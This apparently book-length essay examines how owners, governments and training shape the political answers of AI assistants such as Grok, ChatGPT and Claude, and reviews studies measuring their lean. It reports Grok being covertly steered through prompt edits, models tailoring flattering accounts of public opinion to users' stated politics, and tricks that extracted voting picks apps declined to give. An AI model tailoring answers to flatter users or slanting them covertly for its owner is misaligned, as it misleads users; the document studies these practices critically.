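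The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports how Grok's answers to one question changed as xAI made its next, official changes. In mid-May Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". In June it told a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Musk then accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July its instructions told it to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left had been more violent. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. On 15 July the company restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

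Musk sometimes intervened over a single reply. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own causes (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). That July, users found that the newly released Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts on X before answering political questions. According to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*, xAI seems to have quietly stopped this with another change to the prompt.

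A newspaper proprietor who wanted a new line on political violence had to rely on an editor to carry it out and on reporters who might resign or leak, whereas Musk could change Grok's line with a sentence or two in its prompt. He had almost complete control over the assistant but much less over its users, who posted the strangest replies, mocked them and could switch to another assistant the same afternoon. Hegemony depends on people not noticing that anyone is giving orders, so the cruder edits served it badly. The subtler edits are more worrying because they are harder to detect. To find them, the *New York Times* had to put 41 survey questions to Grok under each of its past prompts.

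### Two governments and their rules

On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

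The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It mainly asks vendors for documents, including a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, and for a way for users to report biased answers. A company can comply with much of the guidance by disclosing what it has done.

The order's best argument is that Google's image generator drew racially diverse Vikings and American Founding Fathers in 2024. An agency has good reason not to buy a system that falsifies history. But the order also lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of an ideological dogma. Informed Americans disagree about how far racism is built into American institutions, and an official who calls one side dogma is taking a position while claiming to be neutral.

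The state's pressure here is commercial. No law requires a company to change the assistant the public uses, and a company can turn down government work. But companies tend to build their government and public products from the same models, so the cheapest way to satisfy a customer as large as the government may be to change the assistant for everyone. State influence through purchasing fits Gramsci's wider formula but has no obvious place in his narrower one, which leaves consent to civil society.

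China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require anyone who offers such a service to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

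A technical document from 2024 requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. Providers also need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, and on these its refusal rate must not exceed 5%. This second bank has to cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes.

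Censorship would need only the first list. The second ensures that a student who asks about the political system gets an answer, and the rule on core values limits what that answer can be. *Large Language Model Soft Ideologization via AI-Self-Consciousness* (2023) distinguishes "hard" ideologization, which bans offending content, from a "soft" kind that conceals its aims and seems to tolerate other views. It uses Chinese censorship to illustrate the hard kind, but the two question banks combine both. They come close to Gramsci's picture of consent backed by coercion, because the student experiences the answer as a helpful explanation while the provider gives it under threat of losing its licence to operate.

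### Whether the values resist their owners

The Chinese rules would be pointless if models were as hard to steer as Zuckerman believes. His best evidence is the *New York Times* test of Grok. By 11 July 2025, the new prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues like abortion and discrimination, according to a *Times* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version for businesses, which ran without the prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

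That test changed only the system prompt. Further training changes the model itself, and it works quite well. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado turned an OpenAI model into a right-leaning chatbot for less than $300 in computing costs. The same year, the soft-ideologization experiment had models write their own training examples for and against an ideology, and the two versions gave opposite replies to a range of questions. Fine-tuning on feedback from partisans can also shift a model toward either side. In early 2025 the American firm Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on some 40,000 prompts about topics that Chinese censors restrict, and published a version that discusses them.

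*Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?* (Walker and Timoneda, 2025) partly supports Zuckerman. Walker and Timoneda asked GPT models about sensitive political topics in the languages of countries with contrasting attitudes. The answers were more conservative in Polish than in Swedish, which they attribute to the training text. GPT-4 was more liberal overall than GPT-3.5, which they attribute to OpenAI's filtering, but the gap between the languages persisted.

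Grok has moved since Zuckerman's lecture, or at least no longer resembles its rivals. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight models through twenty role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8. Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8. Dividing that by the square root of twenty gives a standard error of about 6.9, so Grok's average is compatible with a score of zero but nearly four standard errors below its nearest rival. The wide scatter suggests that xAI has moved the model on some subjects much more than on others.

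In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races in the American midterm elections. Convovo told the models to give one name without hedging, and both could search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that each model gave 1,437 responses, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok. When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 cases and Grok picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Even in heavily Republican districts, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

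Convovo got these figures through the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question, so the figures don't describe what an ordinary voter sees. OpenAI made this point in its defence. According to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), Parikh replied that simple tricks got similar recommendations out of the apps, and that the same leanings could surface in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in the election.

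In a follow-up that bears more directly on Zuckerman's claim, the researchers switched off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Because the researchers changed two things at once, this comparison can't isolate the effect of web search. But in a smaller test that Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes, Grok without the web also refused in 27 cases out of 30. Much of its Republican preference therefore seems to depend on what it retrieves just before it answers. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39% of answers, the site of the activist group Turning Point Action for 23%, and X for 41%. The researchers also found instructions they had not written in some requests to Grok. These results show that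 an assistant can change which side it favors while its trained values stay roughly the same, but they don't prove that anyone at the company, now called SpaceXAI, chose those sources for their politics.

Zuckerman is right that it is hard to make a model consistently express a view that most of its source texts contradict. But owners rarely need consistency. They can train a model on the questions they care about, instruct it on whatever is in the news, and choose what it searches. The values that stay unchanged are mostly the ones nobody has thought to change, like the assumption behind Denise's opinion on sick pay. Zuckerman's passing remark that the owners of these systems have immense power to shape how people see the world may be his stronger point.

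### Models that communities build themselves

Zuckerman proposes building other models from other texts. His favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand with more than thirty years of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that governments there long suppressed. To make the archive searchable, the broadcaster needed software that could transcribe Māori speech. Keoni Mahelona, who led the technical work, first explained to gatherings of elders how machine learning works and asked for their consent. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of speech, encouraged by a contest between canoe-racing teams. The resulting model transcribes with 92% accuracy, and an app now uses the recordings to let young speakers check their pronunciation against their elders'.

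Te Hiku meets one of Gramsci's conditions better than any commercial assistant. The system's users helped make it, agreed to its purpose and still correct its mistakes. But the system turns speech into text and takes no position on anything, so it can't compete with ChatGPT in explaining sick pay. Zuckerman concedes that the archive is probably too small to train a large language model with current methods.

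Apertus is closer to a rival. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. About 40% of its training text, a high share by the industry's standards, is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Most language communities lack the public money and national supercomputer that made the project possible in Switzerland.

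Someone still has to decide how a model like this should answer contested questions. The Swiss team trained Apertus to answer them by following a written charter based on values such as neutrality and consensus-building. These values are attractive and the public can read the charter, but they are also part of Switzerland's own common sense. A community with less money could retrain an existing open model on its own texts and rules, since further training does change how models answer. But the model would still be built on texts someone else chose, and its old answers would probably return on any subject the community forgot to cover.

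## What an assistant's default answer asserts when it takes no side

The reply Denise got about sick pay included no advice on whether to sign the petition, but a reply like that can still imply a position.

If the assistant said outright that sick pay is too low, Denise would notice and could argue. The order of its points is harder to argue with. Two replies may contain the same facts, but if one opens with a packer who comes to work with flu because she can't afford to stay at home, low sick pay becomes the problem and the cost of sick pay a complication. If the other opens with a café owner who has to pay both a sick waiter and his replacement, the cost becomes the problem.

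A reply can also say who holds each view. "Unions want higher sick pay, but economists warn about the cost" sets an interested party against experts. "Public health researchers favour higher sick pay, but business lobbies object" puts the experts on the side of higher sick pay, and both sentences could be true. Whether a view seems moderate also depends on which extremes it is compared with. A rise of 5% looks like a sensible compromise between no rise and 10%, but it looks trivial compared with Norway, where most employees get full pay when ill, up to a ceiling.

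The reply might instead say that sick pay has to support the genuinely ill without discouraging anyone from going back to work. That sentence presupposes two disputed claims, that many claimants aren't genuinely ill and that higher sick pay keeps people at home. Of all the forms, this is closest to what Gramsci meant by common sense. Finally, the assistant could refuse to discuss politics. Denise would then get no help in questioning the present law, and the petition would probably stay where it is.

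A critic can see an opinion in a single reply but has to compare many replies to see a habit of putting employers first. Even that comparison may not expose an assumption treated as settled, because if every reply contains it, the critic has no reply without it for contrast.

### Surrogacy in twelve conversations

In *Senso comune artificiale* ("artificial common sense"), the Italian researchers Murru and Selva (2025) looked for such implied positions in answers about surrogacy from ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They questioned both assistants in November 2024, just after Italy had made surrogacy a "universal crime", which means that prosecutors can charge Italians who use a surrogate abroad. Each conversation began with one of six versions of the sentence "I am an Italian citizen and I am interested in surrogacy". The versions varied the citizen's gender, which Italian grammar shows,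 and whether the citizen identified as right-wing, left-wing or neither. The researchers then asked why Italy bans surrogacy when other countries allow it, what positions Italians take on it, and what the assistant itself thought.

Both models began with the legal ban, the reasons for it and the penalties. That is defensible, since a person considering surrogacy urgently needs to know about the risk of prosecution. But it introduces surrogacy as an offence before describing it as a medical procedure or a way of having a child. Three other frames appeared in every profile, with varying weight: ethics and religion, the exploitation of poor women, and the psychological effects on surrogates and children. A feminist frame, which stressed women's freedom and self-determination, appeared only for left-wing women. Elsewhere, feminists appeared as opponents of surrogacy, as when Claude told right-wing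 women that many Italian feminist associations were against it.

The models also described the public differently to different users. ChatGPT told right-wing women that the public was united against surrogacy and the parliamentary opposition was in disarray. It told left-wing users that the debate was complex and polarized, and labelled the cautious position of some academics and bioethicists "intermediate". Both descriptions concern the same country in the same month, so at least one is wrong, and a user who wonders whether her view is normal has no easy way to tell which.

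Murru and Selva call the result artificial common sense, meaning a stock of familiar, plausible phrases from which the model picks the variant that suits the user. They worry less about false information than about the standard ways of discussing a subject slowly becoming fixed, and views outside the mainstream of either camp becoming even more marginal.

The researchers ran each conversation only once because any answer a model produces is one that a real user might get. This reasonably supports the claim that such answers occur, but it is a poor basis for comparing profiles. If each model had used the feminist frame in one of its six conversations at random, both would have used it with the same profile one time in six, which is too often to rule out luck. In the last follow-up question, women also asked for advice while men asked how an Italian man goes about surrogacy, so the more personal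 guidance that ChatGPT gave women may simply reflect the question. Both models are two years old, and the researchers expected newer versions to answer differently. Their most useful contribution is probably the list of things to look for.

### Balanced and supportive text in the Swedish election

A much larger study accompanied the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) paired 107 policy propositions, most from the online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties, with each of 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a tweet or a policy brief. The researchers gave all the combinations to six models in Swedish. In the neutral version, the prompt did not call the proposition a good or a bad idea. Another model then sorted the texts by whether they supported the proposition, opposed it,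 balanced the two sides or refused the task.

The table shows on how many of the 107 propositions at least half of a model's texts fell into one category.

| Model | Balanced | Supportive | No category reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposition. This doesn't make the models left-wing or right-wing, because "supportive" only means agreement with the proposition as worded. The 107 propositions include both left-wing and right-wing proposals, such as a new wealth tax and lower taxes, or more protected forest and more wolf hunting, so a model that supported them all would have no coherent politics. Grok leaned against a third legal gender and strongly favoured repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition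 Act. Both positions are conservative, but the first counts as opposition and the second as support.

The prompts explain some of the support. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A student given that assignment would also argue for the euro. When the prompt called a proposition a bad idea, every model argued against it at least 97% of the time. The counts therefore partly measure how each model interprets an assignment. The team also has not yet checked its automatic sorting against human coders.

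The study also gives reason to doubt that a model has one default position on each question. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 supportive texts, 25 balanced ones and 37 opposed ones, and refused three times, although the prompts differed only in the writing task. A user who asked for a tweet and a user who asked for a report could get opposite impressions of the same assistant's position.

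### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". It spelled out what this meant in the Model Spec of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), which told its models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, with relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives but without a stance. The models should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. They should follow the evidence on factual questions. Where several views exist, they should give the strongest arguments for each.

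Those rules treated refusal, omission and slanted emphasis as ways of steering the user. OpenAI wrote that declining to discuss a polarizing subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". A user could still ask for a one-sided essay. A business that built a product on the model could also give the model a fixed view of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepted that the people using the product might not know.

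OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It kept the rule on objectivity. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. A woman who mentions that she is right-wing has not asked for a slanted answer, so ChatGPT's flattering account of Italian opinion would break the current rule.

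Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for much the same conduct. Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. By default, it should keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited sixteen models, all since superseded, against their makers' published rules. Anthropic's best model scored 84% on average and OpenAI's 79%. OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions, but OpenAI's best model did worse at avoiding political manipulation.

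### Neutrality as equal approval

The rules call for fairness to each side but don't specify who should judge it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people who disagree should judge it. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. The first step discards any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

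To test this, the researchers recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 divisive issues. They adapted questions from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry, and collected the default answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

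Across all the issues, the balanced answer's approval score averaged 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side. GPT's default answer scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. Grok's default was almost even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides approved of the balanced answer more, which shows why equal approval isn't enough. The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues. An answer written for the participant's own side scored around 0.75, so balance reduced approval by less than 10% on average.

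Balanced answers lost much more approval on some issues than on others. On school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 approval from both sides. Balanced answers did less well on abortion and health care. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for one that took their side, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

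The scores also show less approval than they seem to. On this scale 0.75 means "agree" and 0.5 is the midpoint, so a score of 0.60 is closer to tolerance than to approval. Still, tolerance from both sides is valuable on abortion, and few editors could count on it. Another advantage of the method is that it examines each issue separately. Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more overall, but on vouchers and hate speech most of them did better with conservatives.

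### A disputed fact and a dead dispute

Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual disputes. They suspect that having to satisfy both sides would make answers more accurate there too, but they have not tested this. The 2020 American presidential election shows how it could fail. Recounts and dozens of court cases turned up no fraud that could have changed the result, yet most Republicans kept telling pollsters they doubted the result.

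Suppose an accurate answer gets 0.85 from people who accept the result and 0.35 from people who don't, while an evasive one ("serious questions remain on both sides") gets 0.5 from each. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both stay on the frontier, and the rule selects the evasive one. Now suppose a better accurate answer, which explains how the rumours began and what the recounts checked, scores 0.8 and 0.55. It beats the evasive answer with both groups and removes it from the frontier. The criterion therefore rules out evasion only where someone can find an accurate answer that the doubters also prefer. That may be possible more often than pessimists think, but an assistant shouldn't have to depend on it.

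OpenAI's 2025 rules had a related weakness. They instructed the model to give each perspective attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support, which conflict in this case. The separate rule for factual questions resolves the conflict by putting evidence first. The assistant should say that Biden won, and reserve balanced treatment for the question of whether voters should have to show photo identification.

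Marriage between Black and white Americans presents the opposite difficulty. Gallup found that 36% of Americans approved of it in 1978 and 94% in 2021. An assistant seeking equal approval from both sides in 1978 would have presented the objections respectfully, which would appal nearly everyone today. The formula can't explain the difference, because it gives each side the same weight whatever its size, and the remaining objectors are still a side. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a dispute is over. Stray and colleagues did this by choosing issues on which the public is closely divided. OpenAI named slavery and genocide, and gave the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Most of the difficult cases lie between the closely divided issues and OpenAI's examples.

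The case for such marriages was just as good in 1978, so disagreement about a question is little evidence of who is right. An assistant that waits for agreement before it stops presenting a side will lag behind every minority that turns out to be right, while one that moves earlier is taking part in the dispute. Waiting is probably the better default for a product with so many users, because a company's staff are not especially good at predicting which of today's arguments will look absurd in fifty years. But an assistant that waits is obliged to present unpopular challenges at their strongest.

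### The range that a balanced answer sets

The October 2025 Model Spec includes a sample answer on whether the wealthy should pay more tax. The answer's first paragraph mentions revenue for public services and rich people's greater ability to contribute. The second mentions lower investment, slower growth and capital flight. The answer concludes that tax rates involve revenue, economic impact, and society's ideas of fairness and efficiency.

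The assistant's default answer on taxation leaves out the libertarian argument that people have a right to what they earn, whatever the effect on growth, and the socialist argument that great fortunes buy political power, whatever revenue a tax brings in. It seems balanced partly because of these omissions. It covers only a disagreement between people who already accept that taxation is a matter of managing the economy well.

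Another sample concerns a user who asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer begins with "Absolutely!", and OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that dwells on the nation's unfinished work for marginalized communities. The approved answer is polite, since the user wanted reassurance and didn't ask for a lecture. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a famous speech in 1852 asking what the Fourth of July meant to a slave, and people still raise his question. OpenAI wrote the example to stop a model from moralizing, but in doing so it also decided which view of the holiday needs no defence.

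One remedy is to include more views. Stray and colleagues describe a measure called OvertonScore, which records how many of the perspectives in the Overton window (the range of views that a public treats as acceptable) an answer includes. They object that adding perspectives can only raise the score, even though long answers are harder to read and one group's view may put off another group. Even a perfect score would depend on where the public already draws the edges of the window.

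Even a perfectly balanced answer sets a range of acceptable views, because no answer of finite length can include them all. Whether that narrows a person's thinking depends on what she would otherwise have read. Denise got one side of most questions from her father's newspaper, and she gets two from a balanced reply. One participant who read Gemini's answer on the minimum wage commented, "I didn't think of it that way before." The companies' rules also let users ask for views outside that range, and a good assistant will explain them well.

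But Denise has to know there is something to ask for. The reply was only about how high the weekly rate should be and who could afford it. Watching Tom try to lift a box is more likely to give her the idea that a warehouse whose work ruins people's backs owes them more than a weekly allowance.

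## How far the answers lean politically and culturally

Testing whether an assistant tends to favour one side of politics requires many answers and a stated reference point, such as how a country's population answers the same questions. A skew is a systematic difference between the model's answers and that reference point. The same answers can place a model left of American voters and right of Swedish ones. Most studies find that models lean left of their reference point, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the method.

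### Four ways to measure a lean

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire meant for people. Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, a website that has put largely the same 62 propositions to visitors since 2001. Each has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). The formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working backwards from the results. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one and one affects neither.

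A questionnaire doesn't show whether any real group shares the model's views. For that, researchers compare the model with people who answered a survey. Suppose pollsters ask what the government should do about sick pay, with these invented results:

| | Raise a lot | Raise a little | Leave alone | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 15% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
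| Model, asked 100 times | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one row into another. The calculation adds up each row from left to right and compares the running totals. After the first three options, the totals are 50, 80 and 95 for Democrats, 15, 40 and 80 for Republicans, and 20, 90 and 100 for the model. The model differs from the Democrats by 30, 10 and 5 points, which add up to 0.45 of a step, and from the Republicans by 5, 50 and 20 points, or 0.75 of a step. Dividing by three, the longest possible move, gives distances of 0.15 and 0.25, so on this question the model is closer to the Democrats.

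Neither party's answers match the model's, since 70% of the model's answers are the cautious "raise a little". If the model gave that answer every time, its distance would be 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.32 from the Republicans, so the question would still count as closer to the Democrats. Counting such questions shows which way a model leans but can make mild answers look partisan.

A third method lets the model write freely and has a second model score the text. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. In each pair, people on opposite sides ask for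 the same kind of help, and the grader checks whether both get equally good replies.

Any two replies differ somewhat, so paired tests need a control. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, described identical violations of international law to seven models and swapped the names of the aggressor and the victim. They tested pairs of countries in conflict, such as Russia and Ukraine, and used France and Germany and invented countries as controls. All seven models treated the countries in conflict less evenly than the control pairs.

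Finally, researchers can ask the public to judge slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics and collected 180,126 judgements of slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). This method records what users notice, but it will miss any assumption in the answers that the raters share.

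### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues began the survey comparison in 2023 with OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with American opinion polls. Santurkar complained in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* that some models "simply express the dominant viewpoint of certain groups". The leading models' answers matched the views of educated, liberal Americans more closely than those of the general public, and training on human feedback had moved them towards the views of liberal and richer groups.

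The same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues at Harvard compared GPT's answers with World Values Survey responses from people in 65 countries. GPT most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.7. An American left–right scale would have missed this cultural skew.

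In 2024 Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe prominent figures from recent history and scored how favourable the descriptions were. The descriptions tended to favour different people depending on whether the model was Western or Chinese, and on whether the same model was writing in English or Chinese. The researchers concluded from these differences that models reflect their creators' ideology.

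Later work finds that Chinese and Western models differ on some political subjects but not on others. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 disputes. DeepSeek's answers favored China on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed China on most of them. But Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and found no difference between Chinese and Western ones. The results may differ because the Chinese government has strong views on subjects such as Tibet, but presumably none on Swiss policies such as a minimum wage.

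### What the newer studies find

In the United States, the different methods all show a lean to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from five developers in April 2026. All six fell on the left of the Political Compass and of a Pew questionnaire. Their answers were closer to those of real Democrats than to those of real Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. A model with no lean would score around 50%, so the lean is modest on the typical survey question.

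Democrats and Republicans in the Westwood study agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. On the other 12, the models didn't share a clear slant. Grok's midterm recommendations and near-neutral score on PoliticsBench suggest that it is now an exception to the general leftward lean.

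The models differ much less when they judge presidents. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) had five chatbot configurations, three of them versions of Claude, score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The average was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. Any two configurations disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of comparisons, on average. The scores show a large skew relative to an electorate that returned Trump to office in 2024. They could still be right, because an action can be popular and harmful, but agreement between models that learned from much the same text isn't strong evidence that they are.

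Outside the United States, the evidence is less clear. Bruinsma and colleagues compared Swedish texts from six models with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. The Social Democrats came closest to all six models, but once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Barmettler's Swiss study, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But when Barmettler plotted the models on a map of the Swiss parliament, their average position was nearest the Green Liberals and the Centre party. Both results come from the same questionnaire, so the choice of formula alone can change which party looks closest.

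The models often take the same position on world affairs. When asked directly, all nine models in Alali and colleagues' study answered that the Palestinians are oppressed and that American foreign policy is imperialist. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models react to posts by politicians from 23 countries, and most models supported Ukrainian parties and opposed Russia's ruling party. These positions are familiar in Western universities and newspapers, but some would be unfamiliar in an American election campaign.

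The language a user writes in usually changes the political lean of the answers only slightly. Debevc and colleagues gave their models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, and switching language typically moved a coordinate by less than one point on the 20-point scale. They conclude that the models' politics are much the same in every language, which would mean that a user who writes in Persian gets answers with roughly the same politics as the English ones. However, Alali and colleagues found that on disputes between two countries, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

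### The companies' own tests

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on angry ones, with angry liberal prompts producing more bias than angry conservative ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies showed any political bias, but that estimate covers all replies, most of which aren't about politics. If half a percent of ChatGPT's replies are political, as in American conversations with Claude, OpenAI's figure would allow bias in up to 2% of those replies.

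Anthropic published its results a month later, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes four of the models Anthropic tested and scores how consistent a model's helpfulness and sentiment are across politically opposed prompts.

| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
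|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 86.8% | 42.6% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four in Anthropic's test but first on both measures in the other. Each company used its own model as the grader, which is a reason for suspicion, although Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The larger problem is probably that the tests use different definitions of fairness. A model can write an equally thorough essay for each party and still sound warmer about one of them. Neither paired test measures what a model says when nobody has asked it to take a side, so a model can score high and still lean in its default answers.

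### Changes between versions

It is hard to predict how a new model will lean from the company that made it. Barmettler compared twelve pairs of older and newer versions on the Swiss questionnaire, and six had moved left and six right. Consistency also changed between versions. On the average of the two consistency measures, GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 scored 48.4%.

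An average can also hide a change between versions of a model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones.

Some changes in a model's answers happen without a new version. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. It found gradual drift and sudden jumps, and known updates explained only some of the jumps. Vasilyev cites a 36-week study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right and hedged more. In Vasilyev's own data, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out, and the people using it then had little or no way of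 knowing.

### Whether the lean belongs to the model or the test

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to the Political Compass test changed when researchers reworded the instructions, and changed again when the models could reply freely instead of choosing an option. Since few people ask assistants multiple-choice questions, they argued for tests that resemble real use. They later built one, IssueBench, from 3,916 writing templates based on real users' requests, and the Swedish study adapted it.

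The Political Compass also has mechanical faults. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, making it look distinctly authoritarian. A model that answered at random would land in the exact centre. Their smallest model landed near the centre, but its answers had no consistent direction.

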